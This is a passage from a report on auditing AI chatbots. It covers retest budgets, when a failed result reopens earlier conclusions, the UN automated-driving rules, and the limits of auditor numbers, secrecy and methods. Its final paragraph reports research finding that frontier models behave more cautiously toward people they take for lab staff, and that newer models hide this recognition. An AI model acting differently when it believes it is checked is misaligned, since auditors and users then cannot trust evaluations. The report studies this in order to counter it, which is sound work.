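The programme costs more than the estimate for AAL-1 and less than the estimate for AAL-2. But it covers only one product, and mostly one use of that product, so customers would learn little about the developer's internal models or the security of its weights.

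With only $400,000, the customers couldn't afford this plan. Dropping the annual audit would leave them little reason to trust the weekly retests. They would do better to ask the developer for monthly releases. Twelve retests, six random checks, the checks on the major release, one other full test and the annual audit would cost $362,000. Monthly updates may be larger, though, so the insurer might have to add more than 1% of doubt for each one.

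### When one result should reopen another

A bad result in one kind of check should make the customers reconsider what they concluded from the other. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a company that sells assurance services, describes how to link each claim about a system to the evidence behind it and re-examine the claim when the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. One of its examples is a claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog, which depends partly on how well the ship's vision model copes with poor visibility. If the camera wears out, the engineers know to re-examine that claim.

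If version 31 of the chatbot fails its retest and staff hold it back, the process has worked. The auditor should worry when a version fails after its release, because the process let a faulty version through.

Suppose that version 34 gives nine dangerous answers in the full test, although it and the five versions before it all passed their retests. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A chatbot with a true rate of 5 in 1,000, the most the insurer will accept, would give nine or more only about 7% of the time. The auditor then has to find out why the retests gave no warning:

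- Staff may have tested a different file from the one they released. The finding that they follow the release rule is then wrong, and the auditor has to check every release since the last full test, along with other products that use the same release software.
- Somebody may have rerun the retest until the version passed. The auditor has to look for abandoned runs in the server logs and can no longer rely on that person's earlier results.
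- The retest may have had no questions of the kind that failed. If all nine answers are about a new weight-loss drug, staff followed the rule but the rule was inadequate. The finding that the control operated still stands, but the finding that it was well designed does not.

If the weight-loss drug is the cause, the insurer thinks each update should add 2% of doubt instead of 1%. The auditor fully tests the repaired version 35 and then every third version, which makes six full tests by the end of the year instead of the three still planned. The three extra tests cost $60,000 and tracing versions 29 to 34 costs another $30,000, which leaves $38,000 in reserve. Once the developer has improved the retest and it has worked for a while, the insurer can consider lowering the 2% figure again.

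The same applies in the other direction. How much the auditor retests should depend on what the broken control was protecting:

| Exception in the process | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The head of safety signed a day late, but the version had already passed | Nothing, unless late signatures turn out to be common |
| Staff tested the wrong file | The file they released, and the live version if the developer trained it from that file |
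| An engineer switched off the release block for three weeks | The live version in full, then any version from those weeks that customers still use |
| The developer trained the model on the test questions | The live version, with new questions; the old results no longer count |
| One group of users reached the model without its filters | Every access route, with questions the filter should block |

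The live version should be tested first, because members are using it now. Testing withdrawn versions is still worthwhile if members may have acted on dangerous advice from them. The insurer could then decide whether to warn those members, but these tests are possible only if the developer has kept the old weights and settings.

Desai warns that a developer may dispute a finding or press the auditor to narrow the scope. The contract should therefore specify, before anyone knows the results, which events reopen a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and would include its objections in the final one, but they would not let the dispute delay the audit for long.

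### The UN rules on self-driving vehicles

Regulators of self-driving vehicles have combined the two kinds of check in law. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. As UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe them, the rules require four things from a manufacturer:

1. It has a safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and auditors examine it.
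2. It writes a safety case showing that the system can drive safely.
3. It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
4. It monitors the vehicles in use and reports on their performance. Each vehicle also has to record safety data.

The January draft requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

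Even for such a dangerous product, the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on testing the product with "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a March meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This is probably because no fixed set of track tests can cover everything that happens in traffic. Earlier EU rules, available on EUR-Lex, also combine a management system, an assessment of test results and data from vehicles in use.

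An authority that has all four kinds of evidence can use one to check another. Suppose a safety case predicts one emergency stop in every 10,000 kilometres and the vehicles record three. The authority would have reason to question both the prediction and the procedures used to make it. Similarly, the insurer could have the developer predict how many members will complain about medical advice each month, then investigate if the actual number is much higher.

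The countries voted twice because they belong to two different agreements, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further controls. The US, Canada and China added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for countries to recognise each other's approvals. The rule for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

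UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the responsible working group told the news agency AFP that they would do so in January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the combination works. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

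The European Commission's October proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, more uniform audits of safety management, and recognition of other countries' certificates. The audit proposal suggests that two auditors could still apply the current rules quite differently. A recovery plan would also suit a chatbot, since one bad update reaches every member.

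Two features of the vehicle rules are harder to copy. An authority can refuse to approve a vehicle, while the chatbot's customers can only refuse to buy it. A careful human driver is a natural standard for a car, but a general-purpose chatbot does too many things to have a single natural standard. For questions about medicines, though, the insurer could ask whether the chatbot does at least as well as a competent pharmacist.

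### Scarce auditors, secrets and outdated methods

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. If nobody on the audit team understands how engineers generate training data, for example, the team can't audit that work.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the labour involved. Four people spent 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks in total, on one question at one company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. If each took as much work as METR's question, covering all four at the five major US developers would take 880 person-weeks, or about 19 people working full-time for a year. That isn't impossible, but higher assurance levels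 would need far more people, and each must have rare skills and no stake in the company they audit.

Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other experts who hold shares help if they disclose them. They also note that other fields treat a client that provides around 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven to stay under 15%.

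The researchers propose recruiting more auditors through an accreditation programme with specialist certificates, and through extra training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. They would also give auditors some legal protection, since a small firm may refuse to examine the riskiest models if a developer could sue it over an honest report. An independent body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials, much as a US board does for auditors of listed companies.

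Governments have only begun to build such a system. Besides the laws in Illinois and California, Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, so legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an outside auditor or what independence means, and the signatories' end-of-year deadline for hiring one leaves little time to settle either. Desai's firm sells audits and would probably benefit from strict qualifications, but her objection is sound. She also warns that if audits become too expensive for smaller developers, part of the market will go unchecked.

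Secrecy is harder to fix than the shortage of people. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks even reserving this right defeats the purpose. Customers can reduce the problem by asking the auditor to state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and by having the full report sent to someone besides the developer, such as a regulator.

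Developers can also let auditors work on company premises and devices, or divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. OpenMined's PySyft software uses sealed hardware to protect both the model and the assessor's tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Auditors need more than access to documents. Chiodo says that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need to talk to people. But auditors who share an office with staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Customers could rotate the embedded team every few months and ask a second team that has never worked there to review its conclusions. Rotation would take time, since each new team has to learn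 how the company works.

Audit methods are also falling behind the models. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Standards bodies often take years to update a standard, while models can change substantially in months. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the goals of an audit and leaving auditors free to change their tests. They also recommend writing down the questions, measurements and pass marks before testing starts, so that auditors can't use this freedom to excuse a bad result.

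Models may also treat auditors differently from customers. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce found that frontier models changed their behaviour according to who they believed was using them. The effects were small on average, but models gave AI lab employees more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. The chatbot's auditor needs both to ask questions secretly through members' accounts, to see how the chatbot normally behaves, and to attack it deliberately, to find failures that no member has met yet.
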